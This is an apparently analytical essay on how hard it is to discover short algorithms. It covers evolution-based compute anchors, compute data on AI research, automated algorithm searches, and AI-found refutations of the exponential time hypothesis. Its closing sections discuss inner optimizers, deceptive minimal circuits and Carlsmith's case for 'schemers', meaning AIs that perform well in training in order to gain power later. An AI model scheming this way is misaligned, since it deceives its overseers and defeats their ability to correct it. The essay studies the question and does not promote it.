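A third commenter thought that chimpanzees already have so many human abilities that the hard step must have come earlier. An earlier step would be closer to the period for which octopuses and crows are evidence against extreme luck. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure where the step was, only that it lay beyond the AI software of the time. AI has since advanced much further, which makes a hard module that engineers cannot reach less plausible. But language models learn from human text, which gives them a great deal of information about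 human thinking that evolution didn't have. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about how hard it would be to design an intelligence from nothing.

### Does evolution's cost apply to a designer?

Cotra combined the evolution anchor with five others that require less computation to forecast when transformative AI would become affordable. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In Alexander's summary, he objected that it assumes AI will come from the same process as evolution, when it is more likely to come from changes of approach that nobody can predict.

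The amount of search needed depends on the searcher, so this is a serious objection. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but we can't infer how long an engineer will need to build an airplane from the number of birds that lived before modern wings evolved. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that the argument from evolution needs a separate premise about how engineers compare with natural selection. They added that evolution's record is irrelevant to someone who is confident enough in engineers.

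The main reply is that the amount of computation evolution used can still serve as an upper bound. Engineers could in principle copy the process, so they shouldn't need more computation than evolution did, apart from what is needed for the environment and to make up for any luck evolution had. Cotra uses the estimate in a similar way. She gave the evolution anchor only a 10% probability of being the best guide to the computation needed, but thought it about 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

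She also gave reasons to expect engineers to search more efficiently than evolution did. Animal populations are probably much larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need, because food and space determine their size. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and engineers could design cleaner ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. By her estimate, animals' nervous systems together performed that many every hundredth of a second during evolution, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

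Nobody knows how much of evolution's computation could be saved. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce $10^{41}$ operations to $10^{16}$, which a supercomputer performs in a hundredth of a second. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the amount of computation evolution used gives almost no information about when powerful AI will arrive. It does make it less likely that finding such an AI requires astronomically more computation than evolution used, unless evolution was very lucky.

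An algorithm with a shorter description can still be hard to find. Cotra considered training a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Her median estimate was that this would take about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, compared with $10^{38}$ for a conventional network trained on similarly long tasks. But researchers would first have to design an architecture this compact, and she doubted that they could do so quickly or that gradient descent would work well on it.

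In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that many of the forecast's assumptions had held up but its date in the 2050s had not. The error in the date counts in Yudkowsky's favor, since he expected AI sooner. It doesn't refute the upper bound, because an upper bound allows for success with less computation.

### What AI research has spent

For AI methods, researchers' own papers provide a more direct record. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the computation for every model trained in that work, including the variants used for comparison.

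| Innovation | What it changes | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The overall design of the network | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| RMSNorm (2019) | How each layer rescales its numbers | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| SwiGLU (2020) | One formula inside each layer | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | The balance between network size and training text | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
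| Multi-token prediction (2024) | How many tokens the network predicts at once | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ |

The amount of computation it took to make these discoveries has little to do with how long they take to describe. The Chinchilla result is usually summarized as a single number, about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The experiments that established it took about 2,600 times as much computation as those for the transformer, which is an entire network design.

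A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they calculate the same result more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to check. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Among the others, the computation per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain a small part of the increase.

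The experiments in Barnett's table add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 4% of the training run for LLaMa-3.1-405B. Barnett cautions that these reported figures leave out failed attempts, earlier work that each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. The total is therefore a lower bound on the computation researchers used, but not on how much was necessary, because people with less computing power might have found the same innovations with fewer operations.

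The figures also exclude human thought. Suppose the eight researchers behind the transformer each spent 500 hours on it. If a human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, as Cotra estimates, their brains performed about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, some 360 times as many as their computers did. An AI system that took over this work would need additional computation to do it.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

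The transformer shows how far small experiments can understate the value of a short idea. To measure its advantage over the older LSTM at different scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights, on the same collection of web text. They subtracted 1.9 from each network's error, because they estimated that no model could remove that part, and fitted curves to the rest. For $C$ operations of training, the remaining error was

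$$86.2\,C^{-0.093} \text{ for the transformer}, \qquad 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \text{ for the LSTM}$$

To match a transformer trained with $C$ operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about fifteenfold for every thousandfold increase in computation.

Gundlach and colleagues found that at around $10^{15}$ training operations, a modern transformer with the other improvements they tested was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. Their fitted curves suggest that switching from the LSTM to the transformer increased efficiency by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and 352 at the scale of 2023 models, which were trained with about $10^{22}$ operations. For the 2023 models, they estimated that all the changes they considered increased efficiency by a factor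 of 3,360.

That is still short of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The 22,000-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of hundreds of historical models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that selection bias may have inflated it about tenfold, in which case little of the gain would be left unexplained. Their own total is also uncertain, because it relies on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860.

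The original transformer experiments were large enough for the advantage to show, so discovering it took fairly little compute. Other methods might take more. Suppose a new method is ten times less efficient than the standard one at $10^{15}$ operations, but its relative efficiency also grows as $C^{0.39}$. It breaks even at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or at about $10^{20}$ if it starts out a hundred times less efficient. A laboratory with a thousand ideas could test them all at $10^{15}$ operations each, for a total of $10^{18}$, but it would reject this method. Testing them all at $10^{20}$ would take $10^{23}$ operations, thousands of times as many as the original transformer experiments used.

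Measuring how quickly a method improves with scale takes much less computation than running it at full size. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight older graphics cards, which was enough to detect the difference between transformers and LSTMs. But trends from small experiments can be misleading. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded from such trends that most additional computation should go into larger networks instead of more training text. Following their recommendation wasted little computation at the sizes they had tested, but much more in larger models. The Chinchilla experiments led to a correction two years later, with a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 scale.

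Because gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise steadily without a steady flow of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues evaluate a series of ever larger transformers of one fixed design. The transformers' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. All of the growth relative to LSTMs comes from applying an old discovery with more computation.

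Better training data may account for much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 with improvements in training text, and found that the better text contributed more. But their experiments were small, so they would have missed gains that appear only in large models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress has mainly helped large models, but suggests another reason. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they may have looked for methods that would use it. If so, the research record partly reflects where people chose to search. A method that works well on a single graphics card, like the one Byrnes expects, could be missing because few people have put comparable resources into looking for one.

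## What do recently discovered algorithms show?

When a machine searches for an algorithm, its operators can count the candidates it tries. The searches behind several recent discoveries are therefore better documented than the one that led to the transformer.

### Automated searches

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described AutoML-Zero, which evolves machine learning programs from about 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. They also supplied small image-recognition tasks to test the programs and a fixed outline with separate parts for setting up the memory, predicting and learning. Starting from empty programs, evolution rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The programs were at most a few dozen operations long.

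Real and colleagues reported that accurate programs could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$, which is like having to guess about 40 bits. Listing ten operations out of 65 takes about 60 bits, and a program also has to specify which memory each operation uses. The search was easier than the length of a single solution suggests, because many different programs were accurate enough.

Three years later Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also at Google, used a similar search to find Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights. Apart from a term that shrinks the weights slightly, the whole rule is

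$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

where $w$ is a weight, $g$ its current gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients, and $\eta$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fixed numbers. Only the sign of the average matters, so every weight moves the same distance at each step.

This search started from AdamW, a standard human-designed optimizer. Chen and colleagues also tried two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution from AdamW took about 3,000 days of chip time, because testing each candidate meant training a small network with it. At the chips' top speed, that is about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly 300 times as many as the original transformer experiments used. The winning program still contained unnecessary lines, which the researchers removed by hand.

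Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which was based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. The full method is a table of 2,304 coefficients. AlphaEvolve also found a formula of a few lines that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It compares the processor time and memory a job needs with what each machine has free. DeepMind reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

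AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from a language model to find functions of 10 to 20 lines. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needed only thousands and can work on programs of hundreds of lines. So the programs got longer while the number of attempts fell about a thousandfold. AlphaEvolve had better language models and gave them more information about the problem. People still had to write the test and a starting program, and the language models had learned from a great deal of human code.

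Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) used gradient descent to find a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Human-designed rules are usually short formulas for updating the agent after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and sets targets for the agent to move toward. They adjusted this network so that agents trained by it would earn more reward. The best rule outperformed human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well in games not used in the search. Finding it took about 600 million steps of play per game, or some 34 billion in total, only about three times as many as a single experiment on these games takes.

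This rule has no known short formula. Describing it requires either a list of network weights or the whole recipe for training them. It still took little compute to find because it could be improved by following the gradient, while the search for Lion relied on trying changes and testing which ones helped.

### A hypothesis that had stood since 1999

The exponential time hypothesis is a harder test of what a search can find, because people had looked for an algorithm like this for decades without success. A 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible assignments of true and false, about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Researchers could already do somewhat better than trying them all. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, explains the earliest improvement, which Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Take any condition,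 such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$". Either $a$ is true, or $a$ is false and $b$ is true, or both are false and $c$ is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the number of cases to go through satisfies

$$T(n) = T(n-1) + T(n-2) + T(n-3)$$

and grows like $1.84^n$. Monien and Speckenmeyer's full algorithm for 3-SAT does better still. Its time grows like $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio, as Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes. For 100 variables that is about $8 \times 10^{20}$ cases. A later randomized method that Nederlof describes takes about $1.5^n$ attempts, or $4 \times 10^{17}$.

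Each of these algorithms lowered the base of the exponential. The hypothesis was that the base cannot go below some limit greater than 1. Under its strong form, which covers conditions with more than three variables each, the best possible base approaches 2 as the conditions get longer, so exhaustive search is nearly optimal. In January 2026 Nederlof called the strong form "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

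He also warned against believing that a simple method must be the best one just because nobody has improved on it. In the 1930s Karl Menger asked whether a salesman looking for the shortest round trip has to try every order of the cities. Trying every order takes $n!$ steps, but a method found in the 1960s takes about $2^n n^2$. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps instead of $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The Russian mathematician Yablonski claimed to have proved that some problems require exhaustive search, but his proof was wrong.

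Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that lists reasons to believe several hardness assumptions, including P ≠ NP. Each list begins with many people having worked on the problem without finding a fast algorithm. The draft adds that this "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Those failures were evidence of how hard a fast algorithm was for people to find, which is a separate question from whether one existed.

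According to Anthropic, an internal Claude research model found the core of a subexponential algorithm on October 16, 2026, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model found a different algorithm independently, and the company's preprint is dated October 17. Both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Both take time

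$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$ once $n$ is large enough, which is what the hypothesis had ruled out.

### How the algorithms work

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into separate parts. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no condition mixes the groups. You can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two numbers, which takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. But hard formulas don't split this way. In a random formula, many conditions connect the groups, however you choose them.

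In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain how one version of OpenAI's algorithm gets around this. It embeds the formula in a family of related problems that depend on a number $T$. At $T = 0$ the problem is the original one, and at certain other values it separates. The algorithm counts at those values and then works out the answer at $T = 0$.

Their example has three variables and two conditions, "$a$ or $b$" and "$b$ or $c$". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ is then 1 if the first condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and a similar expression works for the second. Multiply the two expressions and add up the results for all eight assignments. The total is 5, the number of solutions. Now replace $b$ with $(1-T)b + Tc$ in the second condition only. The total becomes

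$$H(T) = 5 - 2T$$

At $T = 1$ the second condition becomes "$c$ or $c$", which doesn't involve $b$, so the problem splits into two independent parts. The part with $a$ and $b$ has three solutions and the part with $c$ has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The graph of $H$ is a straight line with slope $-2$, so going back from $T = 1$ to $T = 0$ raises the total from 3 to 5, which gives the algorithm the number of solutions without counting them directly.

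For a larger formula, $H$ is a polynomial of higher degree. To reconstruct it, the algorithm needs several values of $T$ at which the problem separates, and at each one it must compute the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and higher derivatives. These take a lot of computation because the problem separates only at exactly those values of $T$. In the example, the slope depends on $c - b$, which involves both groups again.

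No single value of $T$ removes every connection in a hard formula. The algorithm therefore lets conditions depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. Once all the summaries are fixed, the groups are independent, so the algorithm goes through every combination of summary values and counts each group separately. Smaller groups take less computation to count but need more summaries. Using fewer summaries or fewer values of $T$ means calculating more rates of change. For very large formulas, OpenAI's construction keeps the computation for all of these parts far below $2^n$, with groups that make up a shrinking share of the variables as the formulas grow.

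*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) analyzes Anthropic's algorithm, which takes a different approach. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of $K$ nodes, with a string of bits connecting each pair. The number of solutions is then the sum, over all possible values of these strings, of a product of table entries. The algorithm rewrites this sum exactly as a combination of easier sums, some of which are subtracted. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

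Each further level of this process multiplies the exponent by a constant factor less than 1, but it works on a network with the square of the number of nodes. With a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$, $L$ levels need about $K = 2^{2^L}$ nodes and multiply the exponent by

$$2^{-L/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log_2 K}}$$

This is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm, and why the gain is so slow. Making the exponent ten times smaller requires $\log_2 K$ to increase a hundredfold, for example by going from a thousand nodes to $2^{1000}$.

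### Formulas too large to write down

The algorithms become faster than existing methods only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider compared OpenAI's algorithms with exhaustive search. Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods and estimated the smallest input size at which its proven running time could be better.

| Algorithm | Formulas | No gain below about |
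|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main version | All | $2^{10^{10}}$ variables |
| OpenAI's version with the best bound | All | $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions |
| Anthropic's, as published | One condition per variable | $2^{33858}$ conditions |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | One condition per variable | $2^{420}$ conditions |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | All 3-SAT | $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables |

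Even the smallest number in the table, $2^{420}$, is about $10^{126}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's better version stops being exhaustive search at $2^{131071}$, but it isn't necessarily faster than exhaustive search at that size. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, Dias and Lima calculate that its proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

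Majdoddin made his improvements within two weeks of Anthropic's discovery, and Claude models did much of the work under his direction. He also proved that fine-tuning the method won't make it practical. By his estimate, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, cites OpenAI's result as a "galactic algorithm", one that nobody could ever run in our universe. He traces the problem to 1965, when Jack Edmonds proposed defining a good algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input. Edmonds warned against applying any such criterion rigidly. Recht is right that the result is useless for solving actual formulas. But the hypothesis was about how running time grows, and researchers had used it to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast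 algorithm, so its refutation mattered to them immediately.

The new result has limits even as a claim about growth. According to Computational Complexity, it brings no improvement for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the old arguments still work with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and the new algorithms are far slower than that.

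### The program was already in print

Hutter's algorithm, a short program that has existed since 2000, solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, apart from an enormous constant. This is because it nearly matches the fastest program with a proven time limit on large enough inputs, and 3-SAT now has a program with a proven subexponential limit. Nobody could have known that Hutter's algorithm was this fast on 3-SAT before October 2026, because nobody had found the proof.

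As with the five-state Busy Beaver, the hard part was finding a proof about a program, and the program's length didn't indicate how hard that would be. A subexponential algorithm was in print by 2000, but nobody proved that it was subexponential until 2026, so the date of discovery depends on whether the discoverer also had to supply the proof.

### Why the search became cheaper

The 3-SAT algorithms that Claude and OpenAI's model found would have worked just as well in 1999, and their shortest descriptions were the same length then as in 2026. The search became easier because the searchers had changed.

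Fourteen million tokens are roughly ten million words. Generating them with a model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B takes about $10^{19}$ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. That is about a quarter of the computation in the original transformer experiments, and a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second could do it in about 11 seconds. Claude's research model may be much larger, but even if it needed a thousand times as many operations per token, the search would have used little computation compared with many machine-learning experiments.

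That figure leaves out the computation used to train the model. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B took more than three million times as many operations as writing 14 million tokens with it. A laboratory that already has a trained model for other purposes can reasonably ignore training when it decides whether to try one more problem. An estimate of the total computation behind the discovery should include part of the training run, but not all of it. Anthropic's statement also doesn't mention failed runs.

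The literature had also grown. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including research on tensor networks from 2022 and 2026 and several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Majdoddin traces one step of the method to an identity about sums of eight squares. Some of the work the algorithm builds on did not exist in 1999, so its conditional complexity, given what was known, was probably higher then. The record doesn't show how much of the saving came from a better searcher rather than a better literature. But human researchers had nearly the same literature in early 2026 and had not found the algorithm.

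### Shorter proofs after the discovery

Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof. Kintali, whose abstract Cook quotes, shows that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. This is enough to refute the hypothesis without working out the best possible running time. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they call an elementary and self-contained proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, says it is 18 pages long, while Dias and Lima put OpenAI's proof at sixty pages.

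Mazor and Pass say the main ideas of their construction are their own, and that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible proofs. They also had two advantages over everyone who had tried before October. They knew the hypothesis was false, so they didn't have to divide their efforts between proving and refuting it, and they could read proofs that worked. Their 18 pages show how short the argument can be for someone who has seen it done, but not that it would have been easy to find in 1999.

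Page counts measure the length of proofs, so they are an unreliable guide to the length of programs. A short proof can describe a long program, and proving that a short program is fast may take many pages. The number of pages also depends on what the reader already knows. Still, even 18 pages contain about 50,000 bits at one bit per letter, far too many for a blind search.

Lion was also simplified, and its formula is neater than the program that evolution produced. Karpathy's 200-line GPT is likewise the result of years of simplification. A method that looks short in a textbook may have been much longer when someone first got it to work. Forecasters who compare the final lengths of past discoveries with what it took to find them will therefore underestimate the searchers' task.

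### The searches that failed

Three weeks before the refutation, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists some of the results, including a faster method for multiplying matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow, who wrote the post, said that theoretical computer science had progressed more in one day than in the previous three decades. He noted that the system had solved less than 10% of the problems given to it.

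If the 372 problems are all the ones it solved, OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700. The failures affect any estimate of search cost. If every attempt takes 14 million tokens and one in ten succeeds, each solution takes an average of 140 million tokens, including the failed attempts. If one in a thousand succeeds, the average is 14 billion. The published token count would be the same in both cases.

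A success rate of nearly 10% on major open problems is very high by historical standards, but it doesn't measure success on unsolved problems in general, because people chose which problems to include. A well-known open problem has a precise statement and often a long literature to draw on. "Find a much better learning algorithm" has neither, and testing an answer may take a large training run. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%, but these problems were also selected, and all of them had answers that a program could score.

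The lack of data on failed searches also makes it hard to learn from past discoveries whether short algorithms are easy to find. Suppose that 1,000 useful algorithms are short and 1,000 are long, and that people have found 50 of the short ones and 5 of the long ones. Ten out of every eleven known algorithms are then short, yet 95% of the short ones are still undiscovered. To estimate the chance of finding a short algorithm, one would have to know how many useful ones remain undiscovered, and nobody knows how to count them. OpenAI's unsolved problems are a record of failed searches, but it is unclear whether each search failed because the problem has no short solution or because its short solution was hard to find.

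## Does training favour inner optimizers because they are short?

AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms because its designers built it to. A network could also learn to search without anyone intending it to, if searching helps it do well in training. Some researchers expect capable networks to do this because a search procedure is a compact way to behave well in many situations.

### Search as compression

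The argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, not on the results of its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this.

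Their simplest example is a maze. A network could solve one long maze by storing every turn or by storing a general method for finding a path. Only the list of turns gets longer as the maze does. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it may therefore produce a method that solves any maze, even if the network has seen only one.

To see roughly how large the saving can be, suppose a robot has to walk through a maze with a million squares, and its route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways to go at each. Breadth-first search explores all routes outward from the start until one reaches the exit. Another method is to follow the right-hand wall.

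| Program | Length | Works in other mazes | Plans a route before moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of turns | 10,000 bits | No | No |
| Breadth-first search | About 960 bits (120 characters of compact Python) | Yes | Yes |
| Wall following | About 800 bits (100 characters) | Yes, if they have no loops | No |

Breadth-first search is about a tenth as long as the list. It may have to visit all million squares, but this adds only about 20 bits if running time counts logarithmically, as in Levin's $Kt$. This supports the argument that compression favors a general method. But the shortest program in the table, the wall follower, isn't an optimizer. Its walk is a kind of search, with many detours into dead ends, but the program never compares routes. A preference for short programs therefore favors general rules, which need not be optimizers.

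Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on length. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. It can use $f(x)$ of them to build a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits of its own in every situation, and spread the rest over all $N$. Each situation then gets

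$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and a procedure that supplies 20 bits costs 500 to build. With 10 kinds of situation, training does better without it, at 100 bits per situation instead of 70. With 100 kinds, the procedure raises the total from 10 bits to 25. The break-even point is 25 kinds of situation, because $500/20 = 25$.

This makes varied tasks more likely to produce inner optimizers, but the result depends on $f(x)$, which measures how hard the search procedure is to find. The model takes $f(x)$ as given, and a short procedure may still be hard to find. The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the search, except that Hubinger and colleagues note that computing power limits $x$. If the network tries candidates blindly, 20 bits means trying about a million candidates for every decision.

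### What the short description leaves out

Running time is the most obvious disadvantage of an inner optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that looked ahead in every game would waste computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push training toward such rules, because the work of finding them is done during training instead of at each decision. They think memory has the opposite effect, since a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer have this kind of memory.

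A search procedure also needs a way to predict what each option leads to and a way to score the result. AlphaZero's tree search would fit into a few dozen lines, but it relies on a network with tens of millions of weights to suggest moves and judge positions. A player without search would need much of the same knowledge. The shared knowledge adds the same length to both designs, so search shortens the description only if the search code and the goal are shorter than the additional rules they replace. Nobody has measured either length in a large network.

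Gradient descent must also be able to reach the algorithm, and it can miss an excellent one if all the similar algorithms perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of an optimizer may have to be in place before it improves performance. A procedure that generates plans and one that judges them are each useless without the other. Shaw and colleagues had a similar difficulty when training networks on parity.

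How strongly training favors short descriptions also depends on the method. Evolution had to compress the brain's design to fit it into the genome, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every weight directly. If compression is what produces inner optimizers, evolution is a poor guide to how often gradient descent will produce them.

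### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimizer?

If a preference for short programs favors optimizers, a preference for fast ones might exclude them. In *Open question*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a mathematical question by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because this serves a goal of its own. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times needs a thousand copies of the same gates. The number of gates therefore measures the amount of computation, and preferring small circuits penalizes computation much as Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes running time.

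He suspected it couldn't. A daemon has to work out whether solving the problem serves its goal. The answer is always yes, so a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured more broadly that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an inner optimizer.

The intuition is hard to turn into a proof. The natural method is to show how to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one, but Christiano pointed out that the daemon's parts could be cryptographically scrambled. No efficient procedure could then find the part to remove, even if a smaller circuit exists.

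Several readers proposed counterexamples. In one, the problem is to simulate any Turing machine for a fixed number of steps. If the input is a machine that simulates a person, even the smallest circuit that solves the problem carries out that person's planning. The example is valid but somewhat unfair, because the optimizer comes from the input. Christiano had expected to need an assumption that excludes such problems.

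Christiano agreed with another objection, based on an analogy with evolution. Evolution gave people a liking for tasty food and friends, which usually led to more descendants, instead of a desire for descendants from which they would have to work out everything else. This saves computation, so a minimal circuit might well directly pursue things that usually go along with good performance, and keep pursuing them in surroundings where they no longer help. Christiano's intuition therefore applies only to an optimizer that reasons from some further goal to the conclusion that it should perform well.

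In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger gave a conditional argument against the conjecture. If the fastest way to solve some set of natural tasks is to run a machine learning process, and that process produces a deceptive policy on one of the tasks, then some natural task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Christiano later called this a "reasonably convincing negative answer", but he kept some hope for methods that penalize computation at every level, including any learning inside the circuit.

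Whether the first condition holds depends on the task. Suppose inputs have 100 bits, and the right answer for each is one of a million candidates. A circuit that uses 10,000 gates to test each candidate needs about $10^{10}$ gates in total, while a table of answers for every input needs at least $10^{30}$. So the smallest circuit can't be a table, but it could use a shortcut that avoids testing the candidates one by one. Proving that no such shortcut exists is usually beyond current mathematics, for the same reasons P versus NP is still open.

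These results bear on gradient descent only indirectly. A network's designers fix its size and depth before training, and an ordinary network performs the same number of operations per input whatever it has learned, so learning a smaller circuit saves no memory or computation. Training may favour small weights, but no theorem connects small weights to the absence of search.

### Simple goals and scheming

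An inner optimizer's description includes its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training could instill either goal, and no one would notice the difference until the agent encountered a blue door. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the goal that takes fewer bits to specify.

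*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether this could produce *schemers*, AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could motivate scheming, because an AI that behaves badly in training is likely to have its goal changed before it can pursue it. One argument for expecting schemers is that far more goals lead to scheming than to the intended behavior. Another is that, among so many goals, some must be simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of it.

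He thought the advantage from simplicity was probably small. A capable model needs to understand what its developers want anyway, so giving it the intended goal only requires a pointer to a concept it already has. If it has a million concepts, a pointer to any one of them takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. That is very little in a network with billions of weights. But a process that gave each goal a probability of exactly $2^{-K}$ would still make a goal that is 20 bits shorter about a million times more likely. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias of roughly this form for whole functions in small networks. Nobody has shown that it holds for the goals of large models, so we can't tell from this argument which goal training will produce.

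Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the counting argument in a 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning would show neural networks can't generalize, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than succeed. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, for example, nearly all the functions that fit the training data do no better than chance on other inputs, yet trained networks did much better on simple targets.

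Hubinger answered that one should count programs or settings of the weights, not functions. A simple function then counts many times because many settings produce it, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalize. This keeps the form of the argument, but its supporters would now need to know what share of the settings that fit the training data produce schemers, and no one has estimated that share. Even then, the count would describe weights drawn at random, whereas gradient descent starts at one point and can reach some settings much more easily than others.

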